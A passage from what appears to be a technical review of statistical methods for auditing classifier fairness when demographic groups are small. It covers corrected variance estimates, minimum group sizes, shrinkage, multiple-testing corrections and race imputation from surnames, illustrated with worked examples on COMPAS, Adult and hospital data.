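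variance of the Y*_k − (1/K) × Σ[(2/n_k − 1/n_k²) × Y*_k(1 − Y*_k)].

They repeated the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true rates, equal sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Equal true rates, unequal sizes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal true rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
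| Unequal true rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The double correction is clearly the best of the three, but 99.7% coverage is too high for a 95% interval. The resampling also makes the intervals too wide when the true rates are equal. For 100 equal groups, they are about 1.7 times as wide as necessary, based on a calculation from the variance formulas. The method will therefore miss some small differences that a more precise one would detect. Lum and colleagues suggest studying other kinds of bootstrap, including one that combines the estimate from the single correction with the interval from the double correction.

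### The Adult income data

Lum and colleagues then trained a classifier on 70% of the Adult data to predict which people earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested it on the remaining 30%, about 14,650 people. It classified 87.3% of them correctly. The groups varied widely in size. White people made up 86% of the test data, while American Indian and Eskimo people, a single category in the dataset, made up 0.9%. The oldest age band contained 0.1%, or about 15 people, and only those who earned over $50,000 count towards its TPR.

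The uncorrected intervals for the variance of the TPR excluded zero both by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals both reached zero. An evaluator using the uncorrected intervals would have been confident that the classifier identified high earners better in some groups than in others.

The uncorrected result is almost uninformative, because its interval would exclude zero even if the classifier's true TPRs were equal across groups. An uncorrected variance is zero only if all the measured rates are exactly equal, which almost never happens in a resample. But the corrected result does not show that the TPRs are equal. The intervals may be wider than necessary, and the smallest groups contain too few high earners to rule out large gaps.

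### Weaknesses of the corrected variance

The correction estimates each group's noise from the same few people who produced its rate. The estimate Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k is zero for any group measured at 0% or 100%. On average, it underestimates the true value by a fraction 1/n_k, which is 2% for 50 people, 10% for ten and 50% for two. Dividing by n_k − 1 instead of n_k removes this shortfall on average. Groups measured at 0% or 100% still get an estimate of zero, but larger estimates in other samples make up for it.

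Neither formula works for a group of one person. The measured rate must be 0 or 1, so the estimated noise is zero, although the real noise is greater than in any larger group with the same true rate. Groups of one are common in the Adult data, but the simulations included no group smaller than ten.

Replacing negative values with zero also brings back some upward bias, because it raises the lowest estimates and leaves the overestimates unchanged. If all the true rates are equal and the groups are the same size, the estimate with negatives set to zero still averages about 48% of the uncorrected variance with two groups, 18% with ten and 6% with 100. This bias matters most to people who average results over several datasets or random splits, so they should keep the negative values.

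A variance also cannot show which groups are worse off. If a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 in nine groups and 0.50 in the tenth, the variance is 0.009. The variance is the same if the TPR is 0.50 in nine groups and 0.80 in the tenth, although the classifier then serves almost every group badly. One neglected group also affects the variance less as the number of groups grows. With 99 groups at 0.80 and one at 0.50, the variance falls to 0.0009. The range is 0.30 in all three cases.

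Many evaluators are worried about the worst-served group, so they need the extremes rather than the measure that is easiest to correct. The excess in the extremes depends on the unknown true rates and has no simple formula. Evaluators can at least use the actual group sizes to simulate the range that would arise if all the groups shared one rate, and compare the measured range with that. For 100 groups of 50 with a shared rate of 0.80, a measured range of 0.28 could arise by chance alone.

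### Other ways to summarise the groups

Meta-analysis offers several alternatives to subtraction. Lum and colleagues mention restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates the true variation that best explains the measured rates, given the noise in each. Unlike the corrected variance, it gives more weight to groups with precise rates, so a group of 15 people has less influence than a group of 4,000. But the standard version treats each group's standard error as known, so a measured rate of 100% with an estimated error of zero distorts its estimate too. *Model-based metrics* (2021) uses a meta-analytic model to estimate a medical model's performance within each subgroup. Lum and colleagues called for simulations to establish which of these methods suits classifier audits.

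A more recent correction, proposed by Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, adjusts each group's counts of true and false positives and negatives before computing any rate. The adjustment is a form of shrinkage that uses information from the other groups. It makes the individual rates more stable, but a summary of those rates can understate the gap because shrinkage reduces real differences as well as noise.

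In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) measure the minimum performance that every group can be expected to receive, rather than the inequality between groups. For each group, they compute an interval of 1.64 standard errors on either side of its rate. Their "pessimist's" measure is the lowest of the intervals' lower bounds, and their "optimist's" measure is the lowest of the upper bounds.

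In the running example, the TPR interval is 0.77 to 0.83 for Group A and 0.53 to 0.87 for Group B. The pessimist's measure is therefore 0.53 and the optimist's is 0.83. The optimist's value comes from A, even though A has the higher measured TPR, because the data on B are too sparse to rule out a TPR of 0.87. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that this can reward an organisation for not collecting data on a group that its model may serve badly. The pessimist's measure rewards collecting more data on B, since that would narrow B's interval and usually raise the measure.

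Both measures use an absolute standard, so a developer cannot improve them, as they could the range, by making the classifier worse for the best-served group. But both can still be too low when there are many groups. With 100 groups of 50 and a true rate of 0.80 in each, the lowest measured rate is typically about 0.65. The pessimist's measure is then about 0.54 and the optimist's about 0.76, so even the optimist's is below the true rate. Himmelreich and colleagues leave the adjustment for the number of groups out of their main formulas but say that it has to be added.

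### When one defendant sets the result

These problems still affect published results. In September 2026, Narla used Fairlearn's standard measures on models trained on the COMPAS data, with a test set of 1,235 defendants in six racial groups. One model, built with gradient boosting, had an equalized odds difference of 1.000, the largest possible value, meaning that the TPR or the FPR was 0% in one group and 100% in another. The test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed only these eight people, the difference fell to 0.296.

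Narla applied a correction to the Lending Club model that equalises selection rates, and the same eight people also reversed conclusions about this correction. The table shows the range of selection rates before and after the correction. Narla's test set from Folktables, a set of US census data on income, has 20,000 records.

| Data and type of model | All groups | Groups of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
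| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 |
| COMPAS, gradient boosting | 0.857 → 0.571 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 |
| Folktables, random forest | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.276 → 0.177 |
| Folktables, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

The correction seems to widen the gap in four of the six cases when all groups are included, but it narrows the gap in all six when the tiny groups are left out. In Folktables, the two groups left out had 5 and 25 people.

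The COMPAS values of 0.857, 0.714 and 0.571 depend on very few people. They equal six, five and four sevenths. Such fractions arise when the single Native American defendant, whose group's selection rate must be 0 or 1, is at one end of the range and the seven Asian defendants are at the other. Classifying one more or one fewer of those seven as likely to reoffend would have moved the result by 14 percentage points.

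Some rates may also be undefined for a tiny group. The TPR, for example, has a denominator of zero when no one in the group is truly positive. Briscoe and colleagues count such cases for 21 measures. For a group of ten people, 286 different tables of the four counts are possible, and 11 of them leave the TPR undefined. Such groups can still be common. At a base rate of 10%, a random group of ten contains no positive cases 35% of the time. Accuracy and the selection rate always have a value, since their denominators include everyone in the group. If software records an undefined TPR as zero, a group with no positive cases can raise the range of TPRs to almost 1.

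### What a minimum group size costs

Leaving out groups below a minimum size is the simplest protection against such results, and Narla's check shows that it can work. But the audit then provides no information about the people in those groups, and Lum and colleagues warn that this may further marginalise people who are already marginalised. In a set of diabetes data used in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), almost half of the groups have fewer than 25 records, so a minimum of 30 would exclude at least those groups.

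The cut-off is also arbitrary. Narla's check removed a category of 25 people from the Folktables results but kept a group of 33 Pacific Islanders, whose selection rate can have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Some studies of educational software use a minimum group size of ten. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) simulated a group of ten alongside 990 other students, with a classifier that made errors at the same rate for everyone. The middle 90% of the measured FPR gaps ran from −0.115 to 0.188. Since 30% of the students were truly positive, only about seven people in the small group were truly negative, and two false positives among them were enough to produce a gap near the top of that range.

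A minimum group size does not guarantee that a group has enough truly positive people to estimate its true positive rate (TPR) reliably. At a base rate of 10%, a group of 30 has about three. To keep small samples from exaggerating the range of TPRs across groups, an evaluator should apply the minimum to the number of truly positive people in each group.

New York City's rule for hiring tools lets auditors leave categories with less than 2% of the data out of the impact ratios. In an example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, a tool assesses 2,571 applicants. It selects 7 of the 17 Native American women, which gives them the lowest impact ratio, 0.789, among the categories that combine sex and race. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. They make up 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could leave them out. The lowest remaining ratio would then be 0.806, for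 Black men, and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule.

A category's share of the data is a poor guide to how reliable its selection rate is. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, a category of four people makes up 2.4% of the data and has to be included. Three of the four scored above the median, so their category ties for the highest rate, which auditors use as the comparison for every other category. In an audit of a million applicants, auditors could leave out a category of 19,000 people, even though its selection rate would be very precise.

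Some researchers weight each group's gap by its share of the population instead of dropping small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people an audit should protect. If the largest permitted weighted gap is 0.01, a classifier could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass.

Weighting gaps by group size can also make a classifier look worse when an organisation collects more data on a poorly served group. Suppose a classifier is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a certain group. If that group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the organisation collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and the two accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14. A minimum group size can also discourage data collection, because an organisation can keep a group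 with poor results out of the report by testing fewer of its members than the minimum.

Tucker (2025) proposes that AI regulations should treat exclusion from data as a harm equal in importance to bias and discrimination. The proposal concerns people for whom an algorithm has too little information to work properly, but the same people tend to be missing from audits. On that view, auditors who drop a group should report its exclusion as a problem.

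An evaluator who leaves a group out of a summary measure can still report its counts, its rate and a wide interval in the full table of results, as with the seven Asian defendants. Instead of setting a fixed minimum group size, the evaluator can calculate how many people are needed to detect a gap that would matter. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) recommends doing this before the audit, to decide whether existing data are sufficient and to plan further data collection. However, Choi and colleagues caution that collecting more data from marginalised communities can mean more surveillance of them.

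## Estimating and testing many small groups

When collecting more data would be too expensive or intrusive, an evaluator can learn more from existing data by using information about other groups to improve the estimate for a small one, and by adjusting tests for the number of groups examined.

### How crossing traits empties groups

Evaluators check combinations of traits because a classifier can show no gap on any single trait and still treat combinations very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population that is half Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women of each race. A classifier marks every Black man and every white woman positive, and nobody else. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people, but 100% for Black men and 0% for Black women.

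Each extra trait multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count the groups that a European audit might need. Three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, not counting age. Detecting a difference between a TPR of 0.70 and one of 0.80 takes about 292 truly positive people per group. For 2,592 groups, that is about 757,000 truly positive people, or 7.6 million people in all at a base rate of 10%, assuming the groups are equally large.

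Groups in real data vary widely in size. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, counted the people in each group of the Adult income data, after merging the rarest racial categories.

| Traits crossed | Median group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender and nationality (US or other) | 5,195 | 963 |
| Gender, nationality and race | 172 | 5 |

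Groups in hospital data shrink just as quickly when attributes are combined. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues use a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. The set includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups defined by sex, age band and race have fewer than ten patients.

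### Shrinkage

Group B's measured TPR of 0.70 rests on 20 people. If the classifier finds about 80% of positive cases in most other groups, some of B's shortfall is probably bad luck. Shrinkage builds this into the estimate by pulling a noisy rate towards a value predicted from the other groups:

estimate = predicted rate + w × (measured rate − predicted rate), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here σ² is the group's squared standard error and τ² is the variance of the true rates around the prediction. The weight w is large when the group's own data are precise or the true rates differ a lot from the prediction.

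Suppose an audit covers many groups, the overall TPR is 0.80, and the groups' true TPRs have a variance of 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 percentage points). B's squared standard error is 0.0105, so its own data get a weight of 0.0025/0.0130 = 0.19. B's estimated TPR becomes 0.80 − 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.78. A group with the same measured TPR but 400 positive cases would have a weight of 0.83 and an estimate of 0.72.

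Because σ² is inversely proportional to the number of people n, the weight also equals n/(n + λ). Here λ is 0.21/0.0025 = 84, so B would need 84 positive cases for its own data to get a weight of one half. *MESD* (2026), which measures how evenly the quality of a model's explanations is spread across intersectional groups, uses this form and lets the user choose λ.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they ask whether a drug works equally well in all subgroups of patients. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulators' guidance already proposes shrinkage for these subgroups, and evidence from identical late-stage trials suggests that shrinkage estimates can predict better than standard ones.

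The evaluator also has to estimate τ², which is the weak point of this method. The corrected variance from the previous section can be used, but it needs many groups. With only A and B, it came out as zero. The weight would then also be zero, and both groups would get the same estimate only because there were too few data to show a difference.

### What to borrow from other groups

Shrinking every group's estimate towards one overall rate ignores how the rate varies with each trait. In the earlier example by sex and age, the TPRs were 0.90 for younger men, 0.78 for older men, 0.78 for older women and 0.62 for younger women, with an average of 0.77. Women average 7 points below that and younger people 1 point below it, so adding the two effects predicts 0.69 for younger women. If their own data have a weight of one half, shrinking towards the overall average gives about 0.70, while shrinking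 towards the trait-based prediction gives about 0.66.

Foulds and colleagues use a hierarchical model of this kind. A logistic regression predicts each group's selection rate from its traits, and the group's estimated rate can differ from that prediction as far as its own data justify. The model is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values as well as an estimate.

To test the hierarchical model, they estimated the ratio between the most and least favoured groups from 1% of the data and compared it with estimates from the full data. On the Adult data, raw frequencies were typically off by a factor of about 8 and the hierarchical model by about 1.4. On the COMPAS data, the improvement was small, from about 1.7 to 1.5. Borrowing information across groups explains only part of the gain, since adding a small constant to every count, which prevents rates of exactly zero, cut the error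 on Adult to a factor of about 2. A Bayesian neural network did worse than raw frequencies on both datasets. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, object that the hierarchical model needs careful tuning and more computation, and they prefer simpler smoothing combined with the bootstrap or a basic Bayesian interval.

Counts of hits and misses also discard information. With a threshold of 0.5, positive cases that score 0.49 and 0.02 both count as misses, though the first was nearly detected. *Model-based metrics*, by Miller and colleagues at Apple, therefore models the scores themselves. It fits a regression of the scores on the true outcome, the traits and other information such as blood pressure, then computes the FPR, PPV or AUC from the fitted distributions.

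Miller and colleagues simulated a population of five million from US health statistics and drew samples of up to 10,000. In each of six versions of the simulation, at least one of their models beat the standard estimate, which uses only each group's own data. The gains were largest in the smallest groups. Tests on samples of 5,000 from 96,229 hospital admissions gave similar results.

But a wrong model can make the estimates worse. When the simulated scores depended on combinations of traits, a regression with only separate trait effects had a much larger error in the AUC than the standard estimate, even for some of the bigger groups. Miller and colleagues advise checking how well the model predicts scores that weren't used to fit it, and using the standard estimate if a simple curve fitted to the group alone predicts them better.

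Herlihy and colleagues model the performance rate directly, so their method also works for systems that produce no scores. Their structured regression has a term for each race, each sex and each age band, a term for each of the 32 groups, and a few clinical averages. A penalty on the size of the terms controls the shrinkage. With no penalty, the regression reproduces the measured rates, and with a very large penalty it gives every group the same rate. The evaluator picks the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

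When everyone in a group has the same result, the group's standard error comes out as zero. To fix this, they estimate one typical spread from all groups together and divide it by each group's size. Ordinary 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true rate about as often as they should, while intervals based on each group's own spread missed it much too often.

In the main test, Herlihy and colleagues treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000. They compared structured regression with the standard estimate, model-based metrics and two classical shrinkage formulas on six measures, including the selection rate, FNR and AUC. Structured regression and the two classical formulas were substantially more accurate than the standard estimate and model-based metrics, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. These three methods differed little from one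 another. Much of the benefit therefore comes from shrinkage itself rather than from what structured regression adds to it.

The gain in certainty was smaller. Structured regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true rate as often as they should. Narrowing the standard intervals by 20% would take about half again as many people, or 31 in a group instead of 20. The intervals from model-based metrics were narrower still, but they missed the true rate far more often than they should.

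*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) treats each group's rate as the sum of an overall level, an effect of each trait, effects of combinations of traits, and a deviation specific to that group. The data determine how much each kind of effect varies, so if sex matters and age does not, the estimate for young women will draw mainly on data from other women. SureMap sets these amounts of variation using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which predicts an estimator's squared error from the same data, so the evaluator does not have to hold any back.

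On the diabetes data, SureMap was more accurate than the standard estimate, a single pooled rate, a classical shrinkage formula and structured regression. It was also more accurate than all four on the Adult data, where a language model predicted people's incomes. On speech recognition, it was about as accurate as the classical formula. In a test on census data, most of the improvement came from the overall level and the single-trait effects, and adding effects for pairs of traits made the estimates slightly worse.

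SureMap can also borrow data from other users of the same classifier. Twenty hospitals that use it may each have only a handful of patients in a rare group, and they may be willing to share group rates and counts even if they cannot share records. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census data and evaluated it separately in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, borrowing typically halved the error of the standard estimate, though it did not help in two of the 50. In a similar test with 20 sets of speech recordings, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in every set. Data from one other user were enough to improve on the methods that used no other user's data.

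### Who gains and who loses accuracy

Shrinkage can hide a classifier's poor performance on a small group. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates lean towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is. Herlihy and colleagues found that, in data on five commercial speech recognisers, shrinkage moved the estimated error rates for Black men (the highest) and white women (the lowest) towards the average.

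The next table shows the effect for a group with 20 positive cases when the evaluator shrinks the group's TPR towards 0.80 with a weight of 0.19. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error over many samples.

| True TPR | Average estimate after shrinkage | Typical error without shrinkage | Typical error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.9 points | 1.7 points |
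| 0.75 | 0.79 | 9.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 10.2 points | 8.3 points |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 11.0 points | 16.3 points |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 11.2 points | 24.3 points |

Estimates become much more accurate for small groups with ordinary rates but less accurate for small groups with unusual rates. If a classifier misses half the positive cases in one of these unusual groups, the estimate would show it missing about a quarter on average. Estimates for large groups change little.

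Shrinkage is usually defended on the grounds that it reduces total error. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that, for three or more averages with normally distributed noise of equal variance, a shrinkage formula has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. In the example, shrinkage makes the estimate for a group of 20 less accurate only if the group's true TPR is more than about 12 points from 0.80. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, only about one group in a hundred is that far away.

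But the theorem concerns the sum over groups, and audits are often done to find that one group in a hundred, whose members gain nothing from better estimates for everyone else. The objection is therefore sound when the goal is to detect neglected groups, and weaker when the goal is to predict the classifier's performance across many groups.

Trait-based predictions can also hide a neglected group. In the fairness gerrymandering example, no trait has an effect on its own, so a model with only single-trait effects would predict a rate of 50% for all four groups. Structured regression and SureMap include a term for each group, which lets them recover the true rates when data are plentiful. But in a tiny group, they shrink this term more than any other.

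Reporting an interval makes the shrunken estimate less misleading. If the true rates follow a bell curve around 0.80, the 95% range for B after shrinkage runs from about 0.69 to 0.87. This range includes a shortfall of 10 points, which readers could miss if they saw only the estimate of 0.78. A careful report would also give the measured rate and its count next to the shrunken estimate, so readers can see how much of the figure comes from other groups.

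Shrinkage also makes the groups look more alike than they are, as noted in the previous section. If every group has 20 positive cases and the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points and the shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.

### False alarms over many groups

Testing each group separately can also produce false alarms. If a classifier works equally well for everybody and an evaluator tests 40 separate groups at the 5% level, two will show a significant gap on average. The chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

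The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%. The Holm–Bonferroni correction gives the same guarantee and finds more real gaps. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Sutariya and Petersen include this correction in their toolbox.

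Other evaluators control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator compares the k-th smallest p-value with a threshold of k × 0.05/m, where m is the number of groups tested. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. Five invented p-values show how the methods differ.

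| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm–Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni flags one group, Holm–Bonferroni three and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Without correction, the evaluator would also flag four, but with no control over how many are false positives.

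These corrections only adjust p-values, so each p-value must already be valid. For small groups, this requires a suitable method, such as the test in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. Corrections also reduce power, the chance of detecting a real gap. With 40 groups, the strictest threshold is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, and an evaluator needs about 2.1 times as many people in each group to keep the same power. For TPRs of 0.70 and 0.80, the requirement rises from 292 positive cases per group to about 620.

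A single test of all the traits together avoids much of this problem. Herlihy and colleagues test whether adding race, sex and age to a regression improves its predictions of the groups' rates more than chance would. In the diabetes data, the selection rate, FPR and accuracy varied with these traits, but they detected no variation in the FNR, PPV or AUC. Because the intervals for the FNR were very wide, they do not conclude that it is equal across groups. This kind of test can show that performance varies, but not which group is worst off.

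The same tests can show whether a combination of traits has an effect beyond the sum of the traits' separate effects, but they can mislead if they treat repeated data from one person as independent. The speech data contain 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers. Herlihy and colleagues found strong evidence of an extra effect of combining race and gender when they treated every recording as independent, but when they first averaged each speaker's recordings, only the separate effects of race and gender remained.

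### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A p-value does not give the size of a gap. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) calculate a bound on every group's gap. In large samples, all the bounds are correct at once with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An evaluator can therefore pick out the most striking group after seeing all the results and still trust its bound.

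The method uses the bootstrap:

1. Resample the test data many times.
2. In each resample, compute how far every group's gap has moved from its measured value, and rescale the movement to allow for group size.
3. Record the largest rescaled movement over all groups.
4. Take the value that 95% of these maxima stay below, and convert it back into a margin for each group.

The rescaling gives a group a quarter the size of another about twice the margin, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Without it, the smallest groups would determine the maximum, and every group would get their huge margin. The bootstrap is unreliable for extremely small groups, so the margins grow much faster below a cut-off, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% of the data. Below it, halving a group's size quadruples its margin. The smallest groups stay in the audit, but their bounds may be too wide to be informative.

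Using the maximum also accounts for the correlated chance errors of overlapping groups, such as women and young women. The Bonferroni correction does not, so it is stricter than necessary.

The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In three simulations, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 records, and 88% to 91% of the time with 1,600.

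Cherian and Candès distinguish between certifying a group, which means declaring that the classifier performs adequately for it, and flagging a group for a harmful gap. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they control the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but for flags they control only the false discovery rate.

They applied the second standard to COMPAS, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with an FPR at least 5 points above the average, and allowing 10% of the flags to be false. The method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. The high FPR among Black defendants came mainly from the younger ones. PPV was significantly low for women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Both sides in the original dispute over COMPAS compared Black and white defendants as a whole, so their figures could not reveal these differences.

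### Weighting gaps by group size

All these methods need a list of groups, and the list cannot include every possible group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong, so they limit the audit to groups defined by simple rules based on the recorded traits. There may still be far too many groups to check one by one, and they prove that finding the worst-treated group is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, they turn the search into a prediction problem and use standard learning methods to look for traits associated with unusual treatment. They used this approach on crime data with 18 protected attributes. An evaluator who finds groups this way should test them on fresh data, which Cherian and Candès suggest obtaining by splitting the test set.

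Kearns and colleagues also multiply each group's gap from the whole population by the group's share of the population, and require this weighted gap to stay below a limit. In the running example, the overall selection rate is 23.3% and group B's is 16%, a gap of 7.3 points. B is 9.1% of the population, so its weighted gap is 0.0066. Group A has a smaller gap of 0.73 points but is 90.9% of the population, so its weighted gap is also 0.0066. A group and everyone outside it always have the same weighted gap.

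Multiplying the product, 0.0066, by the 2,200 people in the test gives about 15, the number of additional members of B the classifier would have to select to bring B up to the current overall rate. A weighted gap therefore measures how many people a disparity affects.

Weighting groups by size also lets an evaluator check a huge number of them without chance results from tiny groups dominating. In a test set of 10,000, the selection rate of a group of 100 can have a standard error of 5 points, which weighting reduces to 0.05 points. For a group of 5,000, weighting reduces the standard error from 0.7 to 0.35 points. The smallest groups, which have the noisiest estimates before weighting, therefore have the most stable ones after it. Foulds and colleagues add that the guarantees of Kearns and colleagues apply to large samples, and that the estimates can still be inaccurate in small or moderate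 ones.

The drawback, discussed in the previous section, is that a small group can have a very large gap and still pass. Himmelreich and colleagues add that disadvantaged people are often underrepresented in data, so a group may be discounted because few of its members were recorded rather than because few exist.

Cherian and Candès show that multiplying gaps by group size can keep the bootstrap stable without holding small groups to a lower standard. They convert the weighted result back into a bound on the group's actual gap. A small group then has a wide bound instead of a lenient limit, and readers can see that the evidence is limited. The weighted gap is still useful for counting the people affected, but it is a poor test of whether each group is treated acceptably.

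### The intersectionality problem

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this trade-off is part of a general difficulty they call the intersectionality problem. Most fairness measures compare the groups' measured rates, which are unreliable when groups are tiny. Some measures regain statistical stability by relaxing the requirement for small groups, but this weakens protection for the people who may need it most.

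They propose three requirements for any measure:

- Minimal justice: the standard must not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination.
- Consistent conceptualization: the formula must apply one idea of fairness throughout. A measure that demands equality but lets a small number of people suffer severe discrimination fails.
- Incentive compatibility: an organisation must not be able to improve its result by collecting less data or by making predictions it knows to be wrong.

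The weighting by Kearns and colleagues may fail the first requirement, and it probably fails the third, since a badly served group's weighted gap grows as its share of the data increases. Himmelreich and colleagues instead propose asking whether performance is good enough for every group, rather than equal across groups, using the optimist's and pessimist's bounds described in the previous section. Both bounds meet the first two requirements, but the optimist's may fail the third.

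To test whether the optimist's bound discourages data collection in practice, they trained models on growing shares of standard fairness datasets. The bound tended to rise as the data grew, which suggests that it creates no incentive to avoid collecting data. But the models also became more accurate with more training data, which could outweigh the effect of a narrower interval. The result is weaker evidence about audits of a finished classifier, where new test data narrow the interval without improving the predictions.

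In the diabetes data, shrinkage made estimates for groups of 25 or fewer much more accurate, which partly answers the claim that small groups yield only meaningless estimates. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models such as that of Foulds and colleagues may be more accurate, but say that these models do not support the same statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval. Structured regression partly addresses this objection because it provides confidence intervals.

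Shrinkage and weighting by size share the fault of discounting the evidence about a small group, but with shrinkage, more data can remove the discount. In a test set ten times as large with the same proportions, B would have 200 positive cases, and the weight on its own data would rise from 0.19 to 0.70. B's weight in the measure by Kearns and colleagues would still be 9.1%, regardless of the size of the test set.

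## Measuring when group membership or true outcomes are missing

Every calculation so far has used each person's group and true outcome, but many evaluators lack one or the other. A US credit card company may have complete repayment records but no data on its customers' race. A hospital may know its patients' race but have confirmed diagnoses for only a few hundred of them.

### Estimating race from surname and address

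Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that US companies offering credit cards or car loans must show that they do not discriminate by race, but cannot require applicants to state their race. Companies and regulators therefore guess an applicant's race from a proxy, such as surname or address.

The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two census tables. One gives the racial composition of the people with each common surname, and the other shows where people of each race live. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person belongs to a race is proportional to

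P(race given surname) × P(place given race).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group X and 40% to group Y. One in 10,000 members of X lives in a certain neighbourhood, compared with three in 10,000 members of Y. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of its members who live in the neighbourhood gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 1 to 2. A resident with that surname therefore has a 33% probability of belonging to X, compared with 60% based on the surname alone.

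Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, doubt that this condition holds, because people tend to live near others like themselves. They add that the census undercounts minorities and that its surname table omits names with fewer than 100 bearers.

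BISG works much better for some groups than for others. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) quotes AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander people, but 0.77 for multiracial people and only 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

According to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to guess borrowers' race in support of a case against Ally Bank over car loans. The case ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics objected that the method exaggerated racial gaps.

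### Assigning a group or weighting by probability

An evaluator can use the probabilities to estimate a gap in two ways. Thresholding assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a limit, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and drops anyone who doesn't exceed the limit for any group. Weighting counts a person with a 70% probability of belonging to X as 0.7 of a member of X and 0.3 of a member of Y. The weighted selection rate for X is the sum of the selected people's probabilities of belonging to X, divided by the sum of everyone's probabilities of belonging to X.

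Chen and colleagues use an invented lender to show how thresholding can exaggerate a gap. The lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in an equally large poor one. Group X makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for X and 30% for Y. A threshold of 0.5 counts everyone in the rich neighbourhood as X and everyone in the poor one as Y. The measured rates are therefore 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points instead of 40. Weighting gives the right answer here because both groups have the same approval rate within each neighbourhood.

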